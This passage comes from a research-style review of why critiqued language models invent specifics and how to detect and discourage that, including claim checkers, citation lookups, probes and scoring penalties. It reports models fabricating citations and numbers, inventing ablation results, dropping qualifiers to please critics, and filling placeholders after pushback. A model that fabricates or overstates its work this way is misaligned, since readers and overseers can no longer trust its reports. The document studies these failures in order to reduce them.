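In these studies, the trained models received a question and wrote a single answer, equivalent to the first draft y(0), with no critique to respond to. If training on rubrics encourages unsupported detail, some of that detail will already be in the first draft, so comparing the draft with its revision will miss it.

In a check closer to a request at the time of use, Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the original model's prompt, and the panel's score for its medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.75. Training with the weak verifier never raised it above 0.38. A checklist can therefore change a single answer far more than this training did, probably because many of the criteria contain the facts they ask for. The prompt also told the model to stay truthful if meeting a criterion would require a falsehood, but the researchers didn't report how many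 false claims these answers contained.

Researchers could test whether rubric training strengthens the response to criticism by running a model through the same loop before and after training, including some requests the model cannot satisfy. If the trained version invented more only after a critique, the training would have made it more willing to give up accuracy to satisfy critics. If it also invented more in answers written before any critique, the training would have encouraged unsupported detail in general.

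Evidence from existing systems doesn't settle the question. Naboulsi found that models without post-training rarely cited anything, but post-training involves much more than rubrics. Chen and colleagues measured how much citation faithfulness four agents lost after content requests. DR Tulu was trained with rubrics that changed as it learned, yet it lost the least. The agents also differed in their underlying models and search methods, so we can't credit the rubrics for the smaller loss.

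## How can invented specifics be detected?

The most direct way to find invented specifics is to compare the revision with the draft and look for evidence for each detail the reviser added or changed. Most of the studies described so far scored the whole revised text instead, which is quicker but mixes the additions with claims already in the draft.

### Comparing the two drafts

The comparison takes six steps:

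1. Split the draft and the revision into claims.
2. Match each claim in the revision with the claim it came from in the draft, if there is one.
3. Set aside the unchanged claims and keep the new and altered ones.
4. Check these against everything the reviser received, including the supplied files, the critique and any search results.
5. If the task allows outside facts, check the remaining claims against outside sources.
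6. Label each claim supported, contradicted or unverified.

The annotation guidelines in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) include a useful test for matching claims. Two claims differ if some possible evidence would support one but not the other. But the guidelines treat "consistently outperforms" and "arguably outperforms" as the same claim, which seems wrong by their own test. A method that won on four of five datasets might arguably outperform its rival without doing so consistently.

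*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) tracks a draft's claims through a rewrite by having a model label each one as kept, strengthened, weakened, narrowed in scope, retracted or dropped. Different models' labels differed mostly on whether a claim was weakened or retracted. This method starts from the draft's claims, so finding additions requires starting from the revision's claims and checking each against the draft.

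Altered claims also vary in how much harm they do. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) grades a claim by the smallest repair that would make it faithful to the evidence. The mildest fault needs only an added caveat, while the worst needs a different conclusion. If "basic Excel" becomes "advanced Excel" on a résumé, for example, the repair has to change the claim itself.

### A worked example

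In this constructed example, a library is reporting on its Saturday reading club. The reviser has the draft, an attendance sheet and the budget, and the critique is "add evidence that the club works". The draft makes 12 claims, 11 of them supported. The revision keeps them all and adds these eight:

| New claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 46 children came at least once | Supported | Attendance sheet |
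| Average attendance was 18 | Supported | Attendance sheet |
| The club cost £2,300 | Supported | Budget |
| The library opened in 1964 | Supported | Council website |
| The town has three primary schools | Supported | Council website |
| Attendance doubled between spring and autumn | Contradicted | The sheet shows a rise from 16 to 20 |
| 83% of parents said their child now reads more at home | Unverified | No survey in the files |
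| A 2023 study of 40 libraries found similar gains | Unverified | Searches found no such study |

The share of supported claims in the whole text falls from 11 of 12 (92%) to 16 of 20 (80%). Of the 8 new claims, 5 (62.5%) are supported.

For private facts, a full record of what the reviser received is more useful than a web search. A search can't settle the claim about parents, because the library may have run a survey without publishing the results. But if the record contains no survey, the reviser made the figure up, even if a real survey happens to agree. It is less certain that the reviser invented the 2023 study, since it might have recalled a real one that the searches missed.

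### Splitting errors

Language models split single texts into claims fairly well. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that, in a hand check of 410 claims, one misstated the original and 13 more made no sense without the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a checker for answers to veterinary questions, found problems with the splitting in 11 of 120 passages, including five where the meaning had drifted slightly.

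Comparing two drafts is harder, because a difference in how the text is split into claims can look like a change in the text itself. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran the same responses twice through VeriScore, a widely used claim checker. The two runs produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses. A simple remedy is to split each unchanged sentence only once and use the same claims for both drafts.

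Splitting can also hide a dropped qualifier. If the splitter turns "has basic Excel skills" into "has Excel skills", the claim will match a revision that omits "basic". Human readers miss these changes too, as Takano's résumé reviewer did nearly half the time.

### Scoring claims against evidence

Most automatic claim checkers follow FActScore, a 2023 method that splits biographies into single facts and checks each against a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. SAFE uses web searches instead. VeriScore also searches the web, but tries to extract only verifiable claims, leaving out opinions and advice.

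*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared several checkers on 6,954 human-labelled claims. The table shows the share of unsupported claims that each checker passed as supported. The extraction score, out of 100, measures how well each checker's list of claims matched the human list.

| Checker | Unsupported claims passed | Extraction score |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 66% | 57 |
| VeriScore | 50% | 47 |
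| FActScore | 47% | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 42% | 65 |
| VeriFastScore | 36% | 46 |
| EAVer | 36% | 74 |

The researchers trained their own 8-billion-parameter model, EAVer, to group related claims and search only when its confidence was low. It still accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. The low extraction scores came largely from splitting text too finely or listing the same claim twice.

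On another test set, EAVer was least accurate on claims it was moderately confident about, getting 67% of them right, compared with 85% of its high-confidence claims and 80% of its low-confidence ones. The researchers give the example "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922". Einstein received the 1921 prize in 1922, so a search returns pages containing both years. An invented detail that is close to the truth may be hard to verify for the same reason.

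Amatya and colleagues' results for VeriScore suggest the opposite. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims, 150 that VeriScore had accepted and 150 that it had rejected. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If they agreed equally often on both halves, VeriScore accepted about 4% of the unsupported claims and rejected about 27% of the supported ones.

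We can see how much this matters by applying both results to the library report. Let U be the number of unsupported new claims and S the number of supported ones. Let a be the share of unsupported claims that the checker passes, and b the share of supported claims that it rejects. On average, the number of new claims it flags is

F = (1 − a)U + bS

In the example, U is 3 and S is 5, so the true support rate for new claims is 62.5%. With Zheng and colleagues' figure for a (0.50), and assuming b is zero, VeriScore would flag 1.5 claims, giving a support rate of about 81%. With the rates from the other study, it would flag about 4.2 claims, giving a support rate of about 48%.

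The two studies used different texts and labelling methods, so their error rates may not apply to a new task. Anyone relying on a claim checker should first check a sample of its verdicts by hand.

The share of claims that a checker finds supported also depends on the evidence it uses. When Amatya and colleagues checked biography claims against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web results, that share fell by about twenty percentage points for models that wrote long answers. The article passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. The procedure above separates "contradicted" from "unverified" because the checker gives a true claim with no evidence the same label as a false one.

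### Checkers that have read the draft

A model that checks a claim after reading the full response can repeat the writer's mistake, especially if the same model wrote the response. *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce this risk. One model turns each claim in a response into a question and records the response's answer to it. A checker then answers the question from the source documents alone, without seeing the response, and the system compares the two answers.

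For the library report, the question would be "How did attendance change between spring and autumn?" A checker that reads only the attendance sheet would reply that attendance rose from 16 to 20, and the mismatch with "doubled" would be obvious. The wording matters because "By how much did attendance double?" would expose the checker to the mistaken claim.

Li and colleagues' system uses the same underlying model for every role. Hiding the answer stops the checker from copying it, but two copies of a model could still misread a document in the same way. The system also focuses on numbers, so it is less likely to catch a dropped qualifier.

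### Looking up references

A reference checker reads each reference's title, authors, year and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication), then searches for them in databases such as Crossref and Semantic Scholar. Completely invented references are often easy to find this way. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) identified 275 papers with invented references from language-technology conferences in 2025 and concluded that even simple title matching was enough to detect those references.

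Avoiding false flags on real specifics is harder than catching invented ones. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* tested five tools on 104 references that the researchers had checked by hand.

| Tool | Problem references caught, out of 33 | Real references wrongly flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
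| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Causes of the false alarms included misread PDFs, incomplete records and gaps in the databases. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problem references were in a single document.

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) ran a larger test with 1,119 references. Checking only whether the DOI worked caught 22% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no database access, caught 92% but wrongly flagged 16%.

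Adding database searches raised GPT-5.1's detection rate from 84% to 97%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 41% to 48%, because the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing. The best results came from the researchers' own lookup tool, which passed only uncertain cases to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Together they had a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate under 4%. However, the researchers developed the tool alongside the benchmark, so they treat this result as an upper bound on performance.

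Checking only the references that a revision added produces far fewer false alarms. Suppose a bibliography has 1,000 references, 10 of them invented. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates, checking them all would catch about 9 of the invented ones and wrongly flag about 159 real ones. If the revision added 30 of the references, including all 10 invented ones, checking just those 30 would still catch about 9 but wrongly flag about 3.

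Real cases can be harder than these benchmarks. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, CiteAudit's checking system was 97% accurate on generated citations and 90% on real ones. GPT-5.2's F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 96% to 33%. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models with web search judged 100 references, half of them invalid, and averaged 38% accuracy, worse than guessing. ERNIE did best at 56%, but it flagged 88% of the valid references along with every invalid one.

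A failed search doesn't prove that a reference is invented. *Testing Our Foundations* found no title match for 239 of the 904 references it searched for in one part of the study. But it classed a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches also failed and some of its details were verifiably false. According to *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), a common innocent reason for a failed search is that the database hasn't indexed the work yet.

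Someone has to read the paper to catch the misused 70% figure in the opening example, because these tools don't check whether a work supports the sentence citing it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that checking whether a legal authority supports a proposition was difficult even when the authority was known.

### Asking again

When we ask a model the same question several times, it tends to repeat real references and vary invented ones. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested this with ten models and 69,557 citations on engineering, climate, medicine and AI, looking up each citation in three databases.

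| How often the title appeared | Share found in a database |
|---|---|
| From one model only | 16.5% |
| From two models | 87.4% |
| From three or more models | 95.6% |
| In one of three runs of the same model | 28.6% |
| In at least two of three runs | 88.9% |

These figures may overstate how well the method works. Some prompts gave the models a list of real papers to choose from. The audit's overall totals seem to include these prompts, since the overall hallucination rate of 42% is lower than the rate for either kind of prompt without a list (55% when Naser asked for classic papers and 74% for recent ones). Naser doesn't state whether the agreement figures also include those prompts. If they do, models may often have agreed simply because they were choosing from the same papers.

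The audit also counted many real papers as hallucinated. About 58% of the citations it rejected were near matches, and when a model with web search checked 75 of them, 71 were real. Counting near matches as real lowers the hallucination rate for Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst model in the audit, from 57% to 23%.

Checking whether a model repeats a reference works best for famous papers. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) manually verified 100 references from GPT-4.1 and found that accuracy rose with the cited work's citation count. Above about 1,000 citations, the model reproduced the details almost word for word. A rule that keeps only repeated references would therefore discard many real but obscure ones, and those may be the ones a specialist critic wants.

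SelfCheckGPT applies the same idea to ordinary sentences. It samples several answers and scores each sentence by how consistent those answers are with it, according to *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026). Because it scores whole sentences, it can't show which detail is wrong.

In a revision loop, the extra samples used to check a detail should come from a model that hasn't seen the draft. A reviser that sees a fake reference in the draft may copy it into every sample, which would make it look real. Matching answers also can't confirm a private fact the model was never given, such as how many parents replied to a survey, because each answer is a guess.

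### Numbers and experiments

If a number should come from a data file, a program can search the file for it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that wrong numbers often match something in the files by chance, so the program has to compare labels as well as values. It will still miss an invented explanation of a correct number.

A checker that sees only the finished text can't verify a reported experiment. Suppose one researcher ran an ablation study, another invented one, and both wrote the same paragraph and table. The checker would have to give both the same verdict. It can notice impossible results, such as percentages that add up to 130, but a plausible invention has no such flaw. Searching the web doesn't help either, because nobody else has published a new result. This is why the AI reviewers of Jr. AI Scientist's papers could not detect its invented ablations.

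To verify an experiment, the checker needs the code, the data and the records of each run, and ideally should rerun the code. The program that runs the experiments should write those records automatically, because a model could invent log files as well as tables.

### Reading a model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers and estimates whether the token belongs to an invented detail. In the simplest version, the estimate for token i is

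p(i) = σ(w·h(i) + b)

Here h(i) is the model's list of numbers for that token, w and b are learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates, places and citations as a model writes. In their prompts, they asked for "as many specific details and examples as possible". Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled the details in each answer.

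The best probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC of 0.90, meaning an invented detail would score higher than a real one 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Semantic entropy, a method based on disagreement between repeated answers, reached 0.71. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of real details, the probe caught 72% of the invented ones. In a text with 90 real details and 10 invented ones, it would catch about 7 invented details and wrongly flag 9 real ones.

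The labels used to train the probes were imperfect. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling process found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The probes can also miss a false relationship between real things, such as a real scientist credited with someone else's discovery. The researchers trained the probes on facts about the world, not on contradictions with supplied material, which are the main concern for a résumé.

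In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) have a separate open model read the source documents, the question and the finished answer. A probe on that model estimates whether any part of the answer lacks support in the documents. The probe doesn't need access to the model that wrote the answer, so it also works on answers from closed models like Claude.

On 2,700 test answers, the probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.89, depending on which model read the answers. When the researchers asked the same models whether the answer contained anything unsupported, the AUCs were only 0.42 to 0.73, so the models' internal activity evidently contains useful information that is missing from their replies. But the probes give one score for the whole answer and don't identify the unsupported detail. They also did much worse, with an F1 score of about 40%, on the output of two stronger models that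 made unsupported statements in only about 10% of their answers.

### Did the critique cause it?

None of these methods identifies the cause of an invention. To attribute it to the critique, we need several samples of both comparison texts described at the start, the neutral rewrite and the fresh answer of equal length.

The neutral instruction should not forbid the behavior being measured. Naser's audit had a control in which the models received the same topics but no request for citations. They produced no citations in 3,030 responses, and Naser concluded that prompts cause models to hallucinate citations. But the control prompts also told the models "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references". The result shows that the models followed that instruction, but it doesn't show what they would have done without it.

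Matching the length of the fresh answer to that of the critiqued rewrite is also tricky. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), adding a request about length cut the share of responses with hallucinations from 84% to 12% in one model and from 73% to 15% in another, so the request evidently changed more than the length. It would be safer to use the same length instruction in every condition, or to generate many fresh answers and choose those closest in length to the rewrite without looking at their content.

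Repeated samples are necessary because a single revision contains few new claims. Even if we treat the eight claims in the library report as independent, 5 out of 8 is compatible with a true support rate from about 31% to 86%. Suppose we produce 20 rewrites with the critique and 20 with the neutral instruction, all from the same draft. If 14 of the critiqued rewrites contain a made-up survey of parents and only 1 of the neutral ones does, the critique is very probably responsible for most of them. The percentage may differ each time, so we should count invented surveys, not exact repeats of "83%".

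That result would still cover only one draft, so a general test needs many drafts, with every condition applied to each. It would also help to give some revisers the missing survey results along with the same critique. If those revisers invent nothing, the inventions were caused by asking for evidence the reviser didn't have, rather than by asking for evidence at all.

A checker's mistakes can create a false effect even in a well-designed test. Suppose a neutral rewrite adds 2 claims and one made after a critique adds 20, all of them true. A checker that rejects a quarter of true claims would flag 0.5 claims on average in the first and 5 in the second, so the critique would appear to have caused inventions. Researchers should therefore have people recheck the flagged claims and a sample of the accepted ones without knowing which text each claim came from.

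## Which critiques reward verified detail?

A critic can ask for more detail without encouraging invention, as long as the reviser can say when it doesn't have that detail. It also helps to score revisions so that correct details gain points, admitted gaps gain nothing and wrong details lose points. Tests of these ideas, most of them small, suggest that clear rules can greatly reduce invention, but that some true detail is lost too.

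### What to do with a request for detail

When a critic asks for something the draft lacks, the reviser can try these options in order:

1. Use the supplied material if it contains the detail, and note where.
2. Search if a public source is likely to have it, and read the source before citing it.
3. Ask the author if the detail exists only in someone's memory or private files.
4. Leave a placeholder if the author can't answer yet.
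5. Make the claim less specific, or delete it, if the text has to go out without the detail.

The reviser of the library's report on its reading club can get average attendance from the attendance sheet and find the number of primary schools in town with a search. Only the staff know whether anyone surveyed the parents, so the reviser should ask the staff. If the survey results are due next month, the reviser can leave a placeholder for them, but if nobody ran a survey, the sentence about children reading more at home must be cut. If the records show only that the library opened in the 1960s, the report can give the decade instead of a year.

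The order matters because a placeholder for a number already in the attendance sheet wastes the author's time, and a web search for a private fact may return another library's figures. The reviser should also be free to reject a mistaken request.

### Rewriting "add more detail"

A reviser told only to "add more detail" can't know which of these options are open. A better critique specifies what information is missing, which sources the reviser may use, and how the reviser may decline. The examples below are constructed.

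| Vague critique | Rewritten critique |
|---|---|
| "Quantify your achievements." | "Give last year's sales if the figure is in the résumé or the attached appraisal. If not, write [sales figure needed] and change nothing else." |
| "The ablations are insufficient." | "Report any ablation in the results folder that the draft leaves out, and name its file. If nobody tested the memory component, state that." |
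| "Cite evidence for this." | "Search for a study that measured this, and copy out the sentence that supports the claim. If you find none, delete 'studies show'." |

Each rewritten critique contains an "if" because the critic may not know what information the reviser has. Each also lets the reviser decline, because a ban on invention often isn't enough by itself, as Takano's résumés and Jr. AI Scientist's papers showed. Naming the sources shows the reviser where to look, much as process feedback did for research agents.

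### Paper Pilot and the citations that didn't exist

Jha and colleagues, who built Paper Pilot, tested instructions of this kind in August 2026 by asking models for citations that the supplied papers couldn't provide. Each of three tasks supplied four real papers and asked for about 600 words on six topics. The prompt required at least one citation for every topic, but none of the papers covered the last two.

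The "ungated" prompt asked for well-cited prose and let the model draw on any literature. The "gated" prompt allowed it to cite only the four papers, forbade invention and unsupported citations, and explicitly permitted placeholders, in a supplied format, for topics the papers didn't cover.

A program then looked up each citation and counted it as fabricated if its identifier didn't exist or belonged to a paper with a different author or year.

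| Model and prompt | Fabricated citations | Gaps marked with a placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, ungated | 0 of 120 | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-4o-mini, gated | 0 of 108 | 58 of 60 |
| GPT-5.2, ungated | 34 of 135 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2, gated | 0 of 60 | 30 of 30 |

With the gated prompt, the models marked 88 of the 90 gaps and fabricated no citations. With the ungated prompt, they marked none of the gaps.

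GPT-5.2, the more capable model, fabricated more because it tried to meet the demand for citations. GPT-4o-mini ignored the demand and wrote confidently about all 60 unsupported topics without citing anything. Neither response is honest, but a reader could see that GPT-4o-mini's paragraphs had no sources.

Of GPT-5.2's 135 ungated citations, 60 were to the supplied papers, so it recalled the other 75 from memory. Of those 75, 41 matched real papers and 34 (45%) were fabricated. In 27 of the 34, the identifier was real but the author or year was wrong. Some of these could be real papers with misremembered identifiers, though the researchers checked five by hand and judged all five to be fabricated.

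A second test asked for a results section with five findings, but the data didn't include two of them, such as a p-value or the time taken to process an image. Without the gate, GPT-4o-mini invented a number for all 60 missing findings and GPT-5.2 for 22 of 30. With the gate, GPT-4o-mini invented numbers for 16 of 60 and GPT-5.2 for none of 30. GPT-5.2, the more capable model, therefore fabricated numbers less often than GPT-4o-mini, although it had fabricated more citations in the first test. The second test used small made-up datasets, and Jha and colleagues call it preliminary.

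### When the critic rejects the placeholder

Another of their preliminary tests comes closer to a critique-then-revise loop. After the gated draft came back with placeholders, a second message read "the editor will not accept placeholders; replace each with a real citation". GPT-4o-mini filled 26 of 36 gaps. Only four of its citations were fabricated, so most of the others were apparently real papers from outside the permitted set. GPT-5.2 filled 2 of 24 gaps and fabricated nothing. It typically refused and asked for a paper on each missing topic.

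The test had no neutral second message for comparison. Still, the models had just left those gaps open, and they never broke the rule on them without pushback. A critic who treats an honest placeholder as a fault can therefore make a model, at least a weaker one, stop following a good instruction. In a loop, the critic should accept a justified placeholder as an answer and not repeat the request.

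The gate was less effective at protecting the wording of existing claims. Jha and colleagues asked the models to make a careful paragraph more polished and compelling for a leading journal. Without the gate, all 45 revisions strengthened the claims in some way, for example by removing words like "may", and 28 of 45 still did with it. The gated revisions added no superlatives but still dropped cautious wording. A critic who asks for polish should therefore list the qualifiers that must stay.

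The system's makers wrote both prompts and ran all these tests, using two models from one company and a shortened version of Paper Pilot's rules. The gated prompt introduced the ban, the placeholder format and the short list of permitted papers together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

### Listing experiments without writing results

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a similar approach to reviewers' requests in *Paper2Rebuttal*. Their system, RebuttalAgent, helps authors reply to peer reviews. It splits the reviews into concerns and finds the passages of the paper that bear on each one. If a concern, such as a dispute over novelty, calls for outside literature, the system searches for papers and summarises them.

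The system then checks whether the existing material can answer the concern and, if so, plans an argument from it. If the reviewer wants a new experiment, the system writes a to-do item for the authors rather than a result. The authors can correct the plan before the system drafts a reply with placeholders for the results. Given the complaint that led Jr. AI Scientist to invent ablation studies, this system should list ablations to run.

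Ma and colleagues tested this approach on real conference reviews. Gemini 3 Flash scored the replies from 0 to 5, and no human author corrected the plans. When GPT-5-mini wrote the replies, the average score rose from 3.48 for a reply written directly to 4.05. The scoring favours concrete actions over general assurances, so a reply that honestly lists work still to be done can score well. The score for supporting evidence rose less, from 2.92 to 3.31, and only from 3.30 to 3.39 when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the replies. All of these scores are a judge's ratings and don't measure how many results the replies invented.

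A prompt can't guarantee that a model follows rules like these. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds programs that check compliance. The system proposes research ideas, and each significant claim must either trace to a document it retrieved or be labeled as the model's own. The label is a useful alternative to a placeholder when the model's suggestion is worth keeping.

### Correcting what is already there

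Some methods look for errors in the draft instead of asking for additions. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early one with four steps. The model writes an answer, lists questions that would test its facts, answers those questions, and rewrites the original answer where the two disagree. If the draft wrongly says a bridge opened in 1932, for example, the model may repeat the error when it answers the question "When did the bridge open?" *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns of this risk when the method is used without outside data.

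*RARR* (2022) follows much the same steps but searches for evidence to answer the questions, then edits the draft to agree with what it finds. In *CRITIC* (2023), the model checks its answer with an outside tool, such as a search engine, and writes a critique based on the result. The critique doesn't have to list a set number of faults, and if it finds the answer correct, the loop stops. Otherwise the model revises and checks again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

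*Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into detecting, critiquing and refining. A small checking model compares each sentence of a summary with the source document. For each faulty sentence, a critic identifies the wrong words, explains the error and suggests a fix. The reviser then changes as little as possible. For the library report, the critique would pick out "doubled", point to the rise from 16 to 20 in the attendance sheet, and suggest "rose by a quarter".

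With a small fine-tuned Llama 3 model, detecting errors in a separate step before writing feedback improved 17% of one set of summaries and worsened 1%, while a general instruction to improve factual consistency improved 11%. With GPT-4, the two methods improved 21% and 13%. Without the separate detection step, GPT-4 improved slightly more summaries (25%), but the small model improved only 1%, apparently because it needed help finding the errors.

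### What newer tests found

*Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes, 2025) compared Chain-of-Verification with RARR on 819 summaries from a collection with deliberately altered facts. The reviser was GPT-4o-mini, and in most tests it had search results from Google, Bing or DuckDuckGo.

RARR usually stayed close to the original text, while Chain-of-Verification often added to it. One altered summary called the start-up Ozy Media "triumphant" and "thriving", although its founder had been arrested for fraud. RARR changed these words to "ailing" and "struggling" and left most of the rest alone. Chain-of-Verification also corrected the description, but added that the company had shut down and its chairman had resigned. Its revision mentioned the arrest, then included a statement that there was no news about the arrest.

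Twenty-five people rated ten summaries revised by each method, and RARR's scored higher, 0.68 to 0.54 on a scale up to 1. The difference may come from the prompts, since RARR's contained six worked examples and the other method's had none. If so, a critic who wants a small edit could get one by showing an example.

Vladika and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that these methods need outside search. A judge model gave RARR an overall rating of 65 out of 100 when it used only its underlying model's own knowledge, and 69 when it used short excerpts from Bing. But the excerpts lowered its factuality rating from 62 to 60, and every other search set-up lowered it further. The factuality rating reached 67 only when the reviser had the original news article, so finding the right source seems to matter more than searching as such.

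*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses a more thorough check. The system splits an answer into claims, searches Google for each, and uses all the pages that support or contradict a claim to estimate how likely it is to be true. The reviser gets the false claims with the evidence against them, and removes claims the system couldn't verify. The system keeps the new version only if a larger share of its claims has support.

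On one set of questions, that share rose by about 21 percentage points on average across four models. But the checker that guided the corrections also scored them. When people examined corrections to 30 answers, they found that the system fixed 67% of the false claims but lost 28% of the true ones. The answers averaged 2.3 false claims and 4.4 true ones, so the system fixed about 1.6 false claims and lost about 1.2 true ones per answer.

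Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also gave the correctors 100 true claims that needed no changes. Their system kept the meaning of 60–87% of them, depending on the model, while CRITIC kept only 20–41%. When the original answers were already about 89% accurate, most rival methods made them slightly worse. A corrector biased toward finding errors can damage accurate text even when it has search results.

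### A score that makes guessing a bad bet

Suppose a revision gets 1 point for each correct detail it adds, 0 for an honest gap and −λ for a wrong detail. If a detail has probability p of being right, adding it earns on average

p − λ(1 − p)

This is more than the 0 points for a gap only if

p > λ / (1 + λ)

| Penalty λ | Add the detail only if its chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
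| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing always raises the expected score, however unlikely the guess is to be right. If every citation to a real paper counts as correct, GPT-5.2's 75 recalled citations would earn 41 points at λ = 0 and 41 − 3 × 34 = −61 points at λ = 3. The gated drafts, which added none, would score 0 for this part under both rules.

"Correct" has to mean supported by a permitted source. Otherwise a lucky guess about a job candidate's skills would earn a point.

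In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose the same rule for tests of language models. The tester chooses a confidence target t, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is λ in the notation above. (The paper gives the penalty for a 75% target as 2, but its formula gives 3.) They also show that if a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, "I don't know" is never the best answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for it.

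Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state how sure the model must be before it answers. A critic could do this too: "Add the date only if you are at least 75% sure. A wrong date loses 3 points, and a placeholder loses none."

This works only if the model can judge its own confidence. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. They also include OpenAI results showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. For private or obscure facts, requiring a source is safer than relying on the model's confidence.

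### When should a claim be less specific?

A student who is unsure of a date may write "September 30" to impress the examiner when "sometime in autumn" would be honest. Kalai and colleagues use this example to show how tests reward overly precise guesses. A scoring rule can correct for this by giving the vaguer answer partial credit.

Let v be the credit for a correct but less specific claim, and q its probability of being right. On average it earns

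vq − λ(1 − q)

Suppose the exact date is worth 1 point and has a 60% chance of being right, while the season is worth 0.4 points and has a 95% chance. If a wrong answer loses λ = 3 points, the exact date earns 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points on average. The season earns 0.4 × 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.23, which is also more than the 0 points for leaving a gap. With λ = 0, the exact date earns more than the season, 0.60 compared with 0.38.

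The less specific claim is worth adding when q > λ/(v + λ). In this example the threshold is 3/3.4, or about 88%, compared with 75% for the exact date. A claim that tells the reader less has to be more likely to be correct to be worth including. Giving such claims less credit also stops the reviser from getting full marks for statements like "the club has had some success", which are hard to get wrong and tell the reader very little.

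### Rewards in training

The same arithmetic applies when developers train a model on a score. Rubrics that mainly reward what an answer includes behave much like a λ close to zero.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineRef*, tried a reward that covers the correction process as well as the answer. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to write an answer with citations, classify every citation and then correct the answer. A citation can be correct, mismatched (the passage doesn't support the sentence) or irrelevant to the question. The model receives:

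- +1 for each citation it classifies correctly and −1 for each it gets wrong, averaged over the answer
- +1 if the answer passes minimum scores for both citations and content, and −1 otherwise, with separate rewards for the first attempt and the correction
- +1 if the correction scores at least as well as the first attempt on both, and −1 otherwise

In one test, the correction raised the citation score from 77.4 to 84.7 and the score for correct content from 38.6 to 43.1. The citation score combines how many citations are sound with how much of the answer they support. Replacing the feedback on each citation with GPT-4's overall assessment of the answer lowered the citation score from 85.2 to 81.1, which is consistent with the argument for critiques that point to a particular fault.

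However, the reward has no equivalent of the 0 points for admitting a gap. The content score compares the answer with a reference answer, so if the supplied passages don't contain what the question asks for, a model that says so would probably fail the content score and receive −1, the same as for a wrong answer. The citation requirement discourages unsupported claims, but nothing in the reward favours admitting the gap.

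Other training methods reward correct answers, penalise errors and let the model abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* helped motivate several of them, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026). Each of these methods builds one attitude to risk into the model, so a user can't ask for more caution in a medical leaflet than in a list of party ideas. The 2026 paper instead trains models to follow a confidence target in the prompt. An earlier attempt at this had failed to produce different behaviour for different targets. The new method covers only whether to answer a question, but a long text would need a separate decision for each detail.

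### What caution costs

A strict rule leaves out true details as well as false ones. At λ = 3, a reviser should omit a detail it is 70% sure of. Omitting 100 such details avoids about 30 errors and loses about 70 facts. That may be sensible for a medical leaflet, but not for a first draft that an expert will check. Paper Pilot's rule also excluded the 41 real papers GPT-5.2 recalled, some of which might have been useful. A looser rule could allow papers from outside the supplied set if the reviser looks each one up first.

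Searching costs little money. When Vladika and colleagues ran their tests, 1,000 queries cost $5 from Google and $10 from Bing, so one query for each of 50 new claims would have cost 25 to 50 cents. The number of model calls can grow faster than the number of searches. The checker in FactCorrector compares every claim with every page it retrieves, which takes about 1,200 calls for 20 claims and 60 pages. Checking only the claims that a revision adds or changes would reduce both searches and model calls.

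Errors by the checker are harder to deal with, because they change what the score rewards. If the checker passes a share a of wrong details as correct, a wrong detail earns on average

a − λ(1 − a)

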